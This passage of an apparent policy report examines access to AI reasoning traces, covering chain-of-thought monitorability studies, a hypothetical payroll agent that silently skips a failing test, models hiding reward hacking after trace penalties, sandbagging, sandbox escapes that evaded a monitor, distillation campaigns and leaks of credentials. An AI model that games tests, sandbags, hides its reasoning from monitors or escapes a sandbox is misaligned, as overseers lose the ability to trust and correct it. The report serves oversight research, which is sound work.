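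The design is weakest when the customer is the attacker, such as a front company that a criminal group has set up to get access. The alert would then show the attackers what the monitor had detected. They could ignore or delete the case and change their methods, much as a best-of-N attacker keeps rewording a request.

OpenAI has a partial answer because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can cut the customer off. But this gives it very little information for judging a customer. A security firm testing a client's network with permission may look just like an attacker, and would have to hand over confidential records to show otherwise. OpenAI lets the customer decide whether to share them, but the customer has little choice if refusing means losing access to the model.

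Anthropic said in its announcement that flags go "directly to the customer" and did not mention keeping a copy. Its enforcement systems and its checks on individual requests still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention. It also decides which organizations are eligible for that arrangement and can withdraw it in response to misuse. These measures should stop many crude attacks and keep out most fake accounts. But the new monitor is meant to catch attacks that checks on individual requests miss, and Anthropic has not explained what happens if the customer does nothing about them.

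The developer should therefore receive at least the category, severity and time of a serious alert, and confirmation that someone has dealt with it. To discourage tampering, the developer could also keep a hash of each record. Nobody could read the conversation from the hash, but an investigator who later asked for the records could use it to check whether the customer had altered or withheld any. Storing hashes would weaken a strict promise to keep nothing, though much less than storing the text would.

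An attacker who spreads the work over several customers' stolen keys poses a different problem. Both companies want to detect patterns across accounts, but if each customer's records sit in separate storage under separate keys, the monitor must combine findings from each. Neither company has said whether it can do this for accounts at different firms.

### What the companies have not disclosed

By early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to classify something as a cyberattack or otherwise unsafe, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Broad criteria could expose customers' ordinary work to investigation. Developers have some reason to keep the criteria private, since attackers would read them too, but they could show them to an auditor.

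Anthropic also had not said how far back its monitor looks. Help Net Security points out that an attacker who knew this could space out requests to avoid detection. Keeping it secret is therefore reasonable, but the secrecy leaves customers unable to judge how much protection they are getting. Anthropic has argued only that it needs to keep data for "a meaningful period of time", which doesn't explain why it chose 30 days.

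The legal position is also uncertain. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it never had their data. Under the new designs, those customers' logs would exist on their own servers, and neither company has said whether a party suing the developer could obtain them.

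The announcements also give no figures for how many attacks the monitors catch or how often they raise false alarms. The developers could let outsiders measure this without exposing any customer's data. An evaluator could open a test account, fill it with invented business records, hide some simulated attacks among them and count the alerts. Running the test with and without giving the monitor the raw traces would show how much its accuracy depends on them.

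## How much overseers gain from raw traces, and whether a wider audience spoils them

People who ask for raw traces assume that they reveal misbehaviour an action log would miss. Developers who refuse sometimes say that a wider audience would make the traces less honest. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much traces help overseers, and the benefit is shrinking as models improve. Nobody seems to have measured how a wider audience affects traces, but several experiments show what happens when developers train on them.

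### Measuring the gain

The gain from a trace, or uplift, is a monitor's accuracy with the trace minus its accuracy without it. Suppose a developer has 200 coding sessions and knows that the agent weakened a test in 40 of them. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions classifies 168 sessions correctly, and one that also reads the traces classifies 188 correctly, so the uplift is 10 percentage points.

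| Monitor | Weakened tests caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 160) | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads actions only | 24 | 16 | 84% | 0.54 |
| Reads actions and traces | 36 | 8 | 94% | 0.86 |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

The last row shows why accuracy can mislead: most sessions are honest, so a monitor that flags nothing is usually right. OpenAI instead uses a score called g-mean². For tests with a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of bad sessions the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good sessions it leaves alone.

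Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive an upper limit on uplift, which is how much more accurate an ideal monitor is when it reads both the prompt and the trace than when it reads only the prompt. The limit is √(2I), where I is the information that the trace adds about the property the overseer cares about. If I is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, it cannot rise at all.

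A trace helps an overseer only if it contains information about what the overseer is checking for. The payroll agent's trace might explain its new export function well enough for a reader to predict most of the code, yet contain nothing about the skipped test. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must be informative about the model's output to be useful to a monitor, but that this is not enough. Real monitors also fall short of the ideal, because they misread the trace or misjudge what they have read. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the bigger problem with current models.

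### OpenAI's comparison of monitors

In December 2025 OpenAI published the broadest comparison up to that point, with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some monitors saw only the trace, some saw only the actions and final answer, and some saw everything. The evaluations were of three types:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
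- In process tests, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

Intervention tests need many runs, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If a model gives the hinted answer in 24 runs with the hint and 9 without, the hint probably accounts for about 15 of the 24. A monitor that attributed all 24 to the hint would be wrong about the other nine or so.

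In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and answers. When OpenAI let monitors of its o4-mini model reason for longer, the ones that read traces also improved faster. But in a test of whether models flatter users, traces gave monitors very little useful information.

Longer traces generally revealed more. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar results with better evidence of how the model reached them. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax", where monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing or intends to do.

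When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", monitors learned more if they could read the reasoning behind the reply than if they saw the reply alone. A customer without access to the traces, such as the payroll engineer, could ask the agent whether it had skipped any tests, but would learn less than someone who could also read the reasoning behind its answer.

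Limited access to traces also restricted the study. OpenAI compared its own models with only three from other developers, all with full traces available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It could not run the same comparison on a current Claude or Gemini model through the ordinary customer interface.

The results come from staged tests, and OpenAI warns that they may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use. The scores can also be noisy. On one test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the monitor's score seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so the test had been counting ordinary mistakes as sabotage that the monitor missed. They now use some of the runs to check that an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor.

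OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models, for as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring. It has also added these results to the cards of several older models, going back to o3.

### The drop with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported that the model was less monitorable than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary that quotes the card at length, describes results for the same three kinds of monitor. Monitors that read only traces caught less misbehaviour than before, largely because Astra writes less, while those that read only actions did better. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system reads both traces and actions, and Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, said such monitors still work reliably.

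Overseers gain less from reading traces when action monitors are better or traces are less informative, so Astra's traces are probably less useful than its predecessors' were for catching destructive actions. But some misbehaviour hardly shows in actions. A model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills may behave just like a model without those skills. OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag without a monitor noticing, and concluded that if the model tried this, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

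Newer models can also control their traces better. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that 13 models followed instructions about how to write their traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. It took this as good news, since a model that cannot control its trace probably cannot hide much in it. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

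These percentages are a warning sign, but they don't measure how much a model hides. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control over traces and monitorability depended on what the models had to control and which monitoring test the researchers used. A model that obeys an instruction about its writing style may still not be inclined to conceal anything.

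OpenAI also gave Astra an extra mathematics task to do unnoticed, and a monitor that read everything always detected the reasoning. OpenAI inferred that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning that it needs to write down, so the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that takes little thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a trace can help a misbehaving agent without mentioning the misbehaviour. That seems right, and it means monitors can reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour than OpenAI suggests. The mathematics test was also easy for the monitor, which knew what kind of task to look for.

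OpenAI warns in its card that if future generations decline as much as Astra did, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. The commentary argues that OpenAI should already have lost much of that confidence, because the card cites evidence from Astra's traces that Astra is well behaved.

### What is driving the decline

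Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says it did not set out to make Astra write less of its reasoning. Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architectural changes and direct training on the traces as causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* also attributes much of the drop to greater ability, but argues that it is too large for that to be the only cause.

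In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models performed better without written reasoning after some changes in architecture and when they had lower perplexity, meaning they were better at predicting text after initial training. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase their control over traces. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

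In OpenAI's March study, a small open model lost more than 90% of its control over its traces during reinforcement learning, which suggested that more training would keep traces honest. The newer study's finding about reinforcement learning weakens that reassurance by showing that the pattern is not general. Its finding about architecture is also consistent with the suspicion that Astra's design contributed, but does not confirm it.

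Perplexity is the most worrying of these causes because developers want to lower it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity reliably do more without written reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. One company's results on one set of text may not represent the whole industry. If they do, monitorability could also decline faster.

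### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, has seen a similar trend in models from several companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

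*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes. When AISI first tested Astra, it cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its results.

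AISI also confirmed that recent models are better at leaving things out of their traces when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use without being told to.

In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

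AISI's result is less reassuring than OpenAI's finding that action monitors remain effective against Astra. The two organizations tested different models on different tasks, so both could be right. But an overseer who finds traces less useful than before cannot assume that action logs will compensate. AISI's sandbox test does not show how many more escapes a monitor would have caught with the traces, which is the figure someone deciding on access would most want.

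AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### How an audience can change what a model writes

Suppose the AI developer shows raw traces to all its customers. The payroll engineer reads "If I mark it as skipped, the run will pass" and gives the session a thumbs-down. Thousands of other customers do the same when they see remarks that look dishonest, rude or confused. The developer could then train the model on those ratings, lowering its score whenever it writes such a remark.

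The model can raise its score by fixing the rounding error or by skipping the test without saying so. The customer might welcome either trace, because both could look equally clean. If the error is difficult to fix, training will tend to favour skipping the test silently. The agent would then behave as badly as before, but its overseers would no longer see the sentence that revealed this behaviour.

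Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI hid o1's traces mainly to protect them from this pressure, and secondarily to prevent distillation. This is an insider's account, but he wrote it two years after the decision.

The classic experiment on the subject is reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). It studied an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by getting tests to pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model used as the monitor, could catch the cheating by reading the traces. The researchers then trained the reasoning model further, reducing its reward when the monitor found cheating in its trace. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model still cheated at a significant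 rate and stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor could no longer catch it.

Anwar and colleagues have since reproduced the effect in much smaller models. In one experiment, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model difficult mathematics problems with a flawed marking scheme that accepted any negative number. A monitor read the traces for signs of exploiting the flaw. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

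They also found that traces can become uninformative when nobody penalizes their content. Training a model to be brief can cause this. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to use fewer reasoning tokens, then had another model grade its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On a set of hard science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Developers have a financial motive to shorten traces whether or not anyone else reads them.

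#### Repairing a trace that has become uninformative

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes a remedy that rewards informative traces without using a monitor. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program calculates how likely each answer is given its own trace and, on average, given each of the traces. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, divided by the length of the answer.

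Suppose the payroll agent writes four traces, and one of them leads to code with a skip marker. If that code has a probability of 80% given its own trace and almost none given the other three, the average across all four is 20%. The ratio of 80% to 20% is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, which is a good score before dividing by length. If the trace contained no hint of skipping the test, the code would be about equally likely given any of the four traces, and the reward would be close to zero. Another constraint discourages the model from inventing a private encoding that links its traces to its answers.

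Anwar and colleagues tried this repair on a model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming problems. It raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Simply rewarding the model for longer traces raised the share caught to only 3.9%. For gpt-oss-120b, the repair recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

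The repaired monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra. For now, avoiding damage to traces is safer than counting on repairing them.

### Traces that OpenAI graded by accident

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally broken its own rule against grading traces during reinforcement learning. The mistake affected some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini, and GPT-5.4 mini. It did not affect GPT-5.5.

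OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability from accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It said it would expect enough of this grading to do damage, kept its policy of avoiding it, and began improving its internal processes to prevent more accidents. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

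The incident is mildly reassuring about small amounts of grading, which fits the finding by Baker and colleagues that the trouble came with heavy training. It also suggests that keeping traces secret is not a reliable safeguard against grading. OpenAI does not show customers its models' raw traces, so no customer's complaint about a trace could have prompted the grading, yet it still happened in several models over several releases.

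*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic has also trained on traces by accident, and suggests that this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their traces than OpenAI's did. Some developers of open-weight models routinely put direct training pressure on traces. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* surveys their published training recipes and finds that the details are often unclear, particularly for agents. Anyone can read these models' traces, but readers may not know how the developers trained the models to write them.

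### Whether display itself does harm

A model does not change because someone reads its trace on a screen. For a reader to spoil future traces, some effect of the reading has to get back to the model. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- **Ratings.** A user who sees both the trace and the answer usually gives one rating for the whole session. Even if the developer means to train only on the answer, the rating may reflect the user's opinion of the trace.
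- **Later training data.** Users post traces online, and the next model may learn from them what readers like and dislike. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the related possibility that models now learn from public writing about how AI companies monitor traces.
- **Awareness of a reader.** In OpenAI's March tests, telling models that someone was monitoring their traces slightly increased their control over them, with no further training.

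Developers can prevent the harm from ratings by excluding ratings from training when the user has seen the trace, or by collecting ratings only from users who have seen just the answer. Either way, they lose some useful feedback.

Keeping traces from customers does little about the other two. Researchers publish excerpts and discuss monitoring whether or not customers can read traces. A model can also expect a reader when only the developer's monitor reads its traces. During AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, although Google does not show customers raw traces. Letting the payroll company read the traces too would hardly change what such a model expects.

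Agents make it harder to keep reasoning traces out of training, however few people read them. Pachocki explains that a modern model's reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training so that the agent doesn't insult a client or mislead a colleague. As an agent does more of its thinking in such messages, less of that thinking stays outside training.

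The evidence therefore suggests that showing traces to a wider audience is dangerous mainly because it tempts developers to train them to look good, and competition could strengthen that temptation. Korbak and colleagues urge developers to treat monitorability as fragile and to consider it when deciding how to train a model. A developer that shows its traces would have to follow this advice while its customers were asking for more polished traces.

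How tempted a developer is to train traces to read well depends on who reads them. Millions of people using a chat app may judge the product by how its trace sounds. Evaluators don't need a pleasant trace, and engineers looking for a bug would rather see an embarrassing remark than lose it. But a developer that learns from them, or from its own daily monitoring, that an agent is cheating will want to fix it. The quickest fix would be to penalize the traces that revealed the cheating, which is the training that went wrong for Baker and colleagues.

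### Whether a summary removes the pressure

If customers read summaries of the agent's reasoning and complain that it sounds rude or rambling, the developer can rewrite the instructions of the model that writes the summaries without changing the agent. The developer's monitors and anyone else with access can still read the raw trace as the agent wrote it.

This works only if the developer doesn't train the agent on ratings from customers who have seen the summary. Suppose the payroll engineer sees "The agent considered skipping a failing test" and gives the session a thumbs-down. Training the agent on that rating would again penalize it for a trace that revealed its plan. The summarizing model sometimes leaves such remarks out, which makes the signal noisier, but over many thousands of sessions the agent could still learn to avoid writing them.

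A summary also moves some of the damage to the customer. An accurate summary of an embarrassing trace is embarrassing too, and a developer that won't train the agent to make its traces look good can still tell the summarizing model to be tactful. The developer's monitors would then keep their evidence, but the payroll company's engineer would lose the warning about the test.

The developer could avoid this by giving deployers the raw trace on request and keeping ratings of either text out of the agent's training. Outsiders would still need to check the training records, since OpenAI's accident shows that even a developer with a rule against grading traces can do so without noticing.

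## What a raw trace gives away to competitors and attackers

A developer can avoid the training pressure that makes traces less honest by ignoring readers' opinions of them, but it can't control what readers do with the text. A thief needs only one trace to steal the payroll company's database password, while a competitor needs thousands to copy the model's debugging skill, so a rule that stops the competitor may not stop the thief.

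### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

In distillation, a competitor trains a student model to predict each token of a teacher model's text from the question and the tokens before it. If the text is only an answer, the student has to learn to produce it directly from the question. A trace adds thousands of small steps to learn from, including those where the teacher chooses a method, finds a mistake and checks the result.

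*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured the difference. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read, and the students were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study used 10,000 questions and tested the students on science and mathematics problems (JEEBench), competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved.

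| Training material | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 42.1 | 13.1 |
| Answers only | 21.6 | 61.0 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 44.0 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 11.7 |
| Full traces and answers | 43.7 | 72.2 | 33.2 | 23.8 | 59.6 | 9.8 |

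Training Qwen on full traces raised its JEEBench score by about 15 percentage points, while training it on answers alone lowered the score. The programming results were much weaker, and Llama's score fell whatever it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too mathematical in style for the programming test.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with Qwen3 teachers. Its figures imply that a student trained on full traces scored about 2.2 times as high as one trained on answers, but only about 1.3 times as high as one trained on summaries. Summaries therefore helped the student much more than answers did, although they added little in Zhang's experiment.

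An answer can also contain a good deal of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.4 mini has to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). In the visible answer, the model sets up the equation (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4) and solves it to get k = −1/3. The summary contains only the plan to compute the vectors, set up a proportion and solve it. Here a student would learn more from the answer than from the summary, and could learn the method even with the trace hidden.

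A student model may not need the parts of a trace that an overseer values most. Zhang and colleagues had another model reconstruct R1's traces from summaries and answers. Qwen scored higher on MATH500 after training on the reconstructions than after training on the originals (74.4% against 72.2%). They think this is because the reconstructions tend to leave out the originals' dead ends. The difference is small, and the reconstructing model had already learned from other R1 traces. But the result suggests that a summary that keeps the method and drops the false starts could hinder an overseer more than a competitor.

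### Whether summaries prevent copying

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents protecting exact traces as important for cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first by imitation and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries. O'Shei gives no model sizes or scores, so it's hard to tell how much time the advantage would save a competitor.

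The result fits poorly with the finding by Javaheri and colleagues that reinforcement learning almost erased the advantage of full traces. They explain their finding using pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If a student solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts, it has about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If distillation raises its success rate to 2%, that chance rises to about 73%. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur, so it has far more to reward in the second case. Inexact borrowed reasoning is therefore enough if it gets the student to succeed occasionally, because further training can then make those successes reliable.

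Both results could be right. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with students of at most 3 billion parameters, and expanded the summaries before training on them. OpenAI tested work that probably depends more on long sequences of decisions, and it used only light reinforcement learning. If OpenAI trained its students on the summaries without expanding them, its comparison would also understate what a determined competitor could do. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to extend to coding agents, because these agents produce many visible intermediate outputs, but they have not tested this.

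For now, the evidence suggests that summaries make copying more expensive but don't prevent it, and the extra expense may be small. Zhang and colleagues paid about $173 to collect 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini. When they trained Qwen directly on this material, it scored 1.6% on JEEBench. It scored 43.7% when they first turned the material into full-length reasoning.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

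Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
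| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic mentions efforts to obtain Claude's reasoning in only two of the campaigns. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and, according to Anthropic, wanted examples of an agent at work. It moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

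Any customer receives much of what MiniMax sought. The payroll company has to see which files its agent edited and which commands it ran, and a competitor could train a student model on the same record. Hiding the reasoning between those actions makes the record less useful for training, but Anthropic's account suggests that competitors still find it worth collecting on a very large scale.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, argues that the campaigns are a strategic threat to the United States. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens to teach R1 by imitation, and CNAS says each developer's share of the extracted tokens would exceed that by orders of magnitude. An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times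 as large, and the split was far from equal. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, or under 4 billion tokens by the same method. The amounts are still large, but much more significant for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Lambert thinks the alarm over distillation has gone too far. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he points out that training on other models' outputs is standard practice. His own institute does it, Nvidia has built models that learned largely from Chinese ones, and Elon Musk said in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. He would call what the Chinese developers did jailbreaking or abuse of an interface. He worries that hasty laws against distillation would hurt American academics and small companies that depend on open-weight models.

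He objects to the term and the policy response more than to hidden traces. He agrees that traces are very useful for training and that nobody should be able to extract information a developer meant to withhold. An earlier Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, describes present-day distillation as a form of synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Developers mix this text with a lot of other data, so it is hard to tell how much of the final model's ability came from any one source.

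*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is more dismissive. It accepts that text from leading models gives a new reasoning model an efficient start, but calls the overall effect "oversold" and doubts that losing access would slow Chinese developers much. CNAS, however, argues that competitive companies would be making a remarkable mistake if they spent so much effort on something that did not benefit them. That inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the companies expect a benefit, not how large it is.

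CNAS acknowledges that outsiders cannot directly measure the benefit of copying. They would need the developer's private data and hundreds of millions of dollars to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied material. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied those skills or that they concentrated on useful ones.

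Open-weight models weaken the case for secrecy in another way. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that the best of them are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so there is no need to use Claude or GPT. This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench both after learning from R1's openly readable traces and after learning from the reasoning they reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these problems. A hidden trace is therefore most valuable to a competitor when it shows how to do something that no open-weight model can do yet.

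That might describe advanced hacking, where the safety argument is strongest. *Adversarial Distillation* also raises Anthropic's concern that a student model gains coding skills but little or no safety training. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded. It has no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Thousands of examples of successful security work contain very few refusals for a student model to imitate, and the competitor has no obligation to add any.

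### How distillation bears on vetted readers

A year of ordinary work could give a customer enough traces for a small distillation experiment. If the payroll company's engineers ran a total of 40 sessions a day for 250 working days, they would have 10,000 traces, the number of examples Zhang and colleagues used. At 20,000 tokens per trace, that is 200 million tokens. But most of the traces would concern payroll software, so they would be poor data for teaching a student model physics or hacking. At the same rate, the company would need 1,600 years to match the number of exchanges in Anthropic's report.

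Limiting access to a few evaluators does not by itself keep the volume of exposed traces small. Evaluators may need many traces, and these are more useful to a competitor because evaluators choose difficult tasks. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation probably came to more than a billion tokens, though not all of that text was reasoning. For comparison, CNAS estimates that a trace-extraction campaign reported by Google involved 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens.

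Evaluators work on the developer's premises or equipment, where it would be hard to copy a billion tokens unnoticed. A deployer's contract can forbid training on traces, and the developer can watch for unusual use, such as a payroll company suddenly asking thousands of physics questions. The risk of distillation therefore justifies controlling how vetted readers get traces and how many they can take away, but not refusing to let them read any.

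### Dangerous detail behind a refusal

Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in traces even when the model refused the request in its visible answer, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about a trace-extraction effort that began in July 2026, also warns that a trace can reveal what the answer withheld.

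A developer that keeps its promise not to train its model to make traces look better leaves such details in place. The policy makes traces useful to overseers, but it also makes some of them more dangerous to publish.

Neither source reports how often this occurs or how much the details would help someone who could also search a library. But unlike distillation, which takes many traces, this harm could come from one good description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and nobody can change that description after it leaks as they would a stolen password.

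A summary should prevent most of this harm if the provider filters it for dangerous content. The summarizing model still has to recognize which details are dangerous, and summaries of Gemini's reasoning have included passwords that Gemini kept out of its answers. A provider should check the finished summary with a separate classifier.

The payroll company has no use for weapons information, so its provider could withhold such passages from an otherwise complete trace. The main drawback would be that it sometimes withheld a harmless passage. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon needs the weapons passages, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. Government laboratories already employ people who handle such material. The danger is a reason to require security clearance and a secure room, but not to keep the trace from them.

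### Reasoning about whether to refuse

Zhang and colleagues list safety policies among the sensitive information that traces may contain. Someone who reads the reasoning behind a refusal may learn which part of the request led to it, how the model interpreted its rules and whether it nearly decided to help. An attacker would therefore learn more from each failed request than from a refusal alone, and could use that to choose the next attempt.

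The same information can help an honest customer. If the payroll engineer asks the agent to look for security holes in the company's own database, the agent might refuse because nothing in the request shows that the engineer has permission. Knowing the reason for the refusal, the engineer could supply the missing evidence, but an attacker could learn what evidence to fake.

A short summary such as "I can't confirm that this test is authorized" would also help both of them, but it would reveal less than several pages of deliberation. To protect the safeguard completely, the provider would have to leave the reason out of both the summary and the answer, and honest users would then have to guess what went wrong. It seems sensible to give the general public a brief reason and hide the deliberation, at least for requests involving serious harm.

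Hiding this reasoning from qualified evaluators would be a mistake. A model might refuse a dangerous request because of the danger or only because of a suspicious word, and in the second case rewording the request would probably get past the refusal. Evaluators can find such weaknesses by trying many requests, but reading traces helps them choose which requests to try. They should report a serious weakness to the developer and allow time for a repair before publishing it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

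Deployers fall somewhere in between. The payroll company has a good claim to know why its agent refused legitimate work, but it rarely needs the model's full deliberation about an attack. If a thief were using the company's account, sending that deliberation to the account would help the thief improve the attack. The company's security team could get it through a separate channel.

### Personal data and passwords

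Green and colleagues found in *Leaky Thoughts* that telling models to keep private details out of their traces does little good. Lu and colleagues cite three later studies, from 2025 and 2026, which propose teaching models to reason with more regard for privacy, filtering the text as the model writes it, or adjusting the model's internal activity to steer it away from private details. The first and last approaches deserve caution, because an overseer would have to make sure that a model that learned to leave out names had not also learned to leave out misconduct.

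Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks from public sources and recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, according to Schneier's excerpt. That is about one credential per 1,700 blocks, but an agent may write dozens of blocks in a session, and a single working key can open a whole database. The sample came from programmers who had chosen to share their logs, so private business sessions may well contain more.

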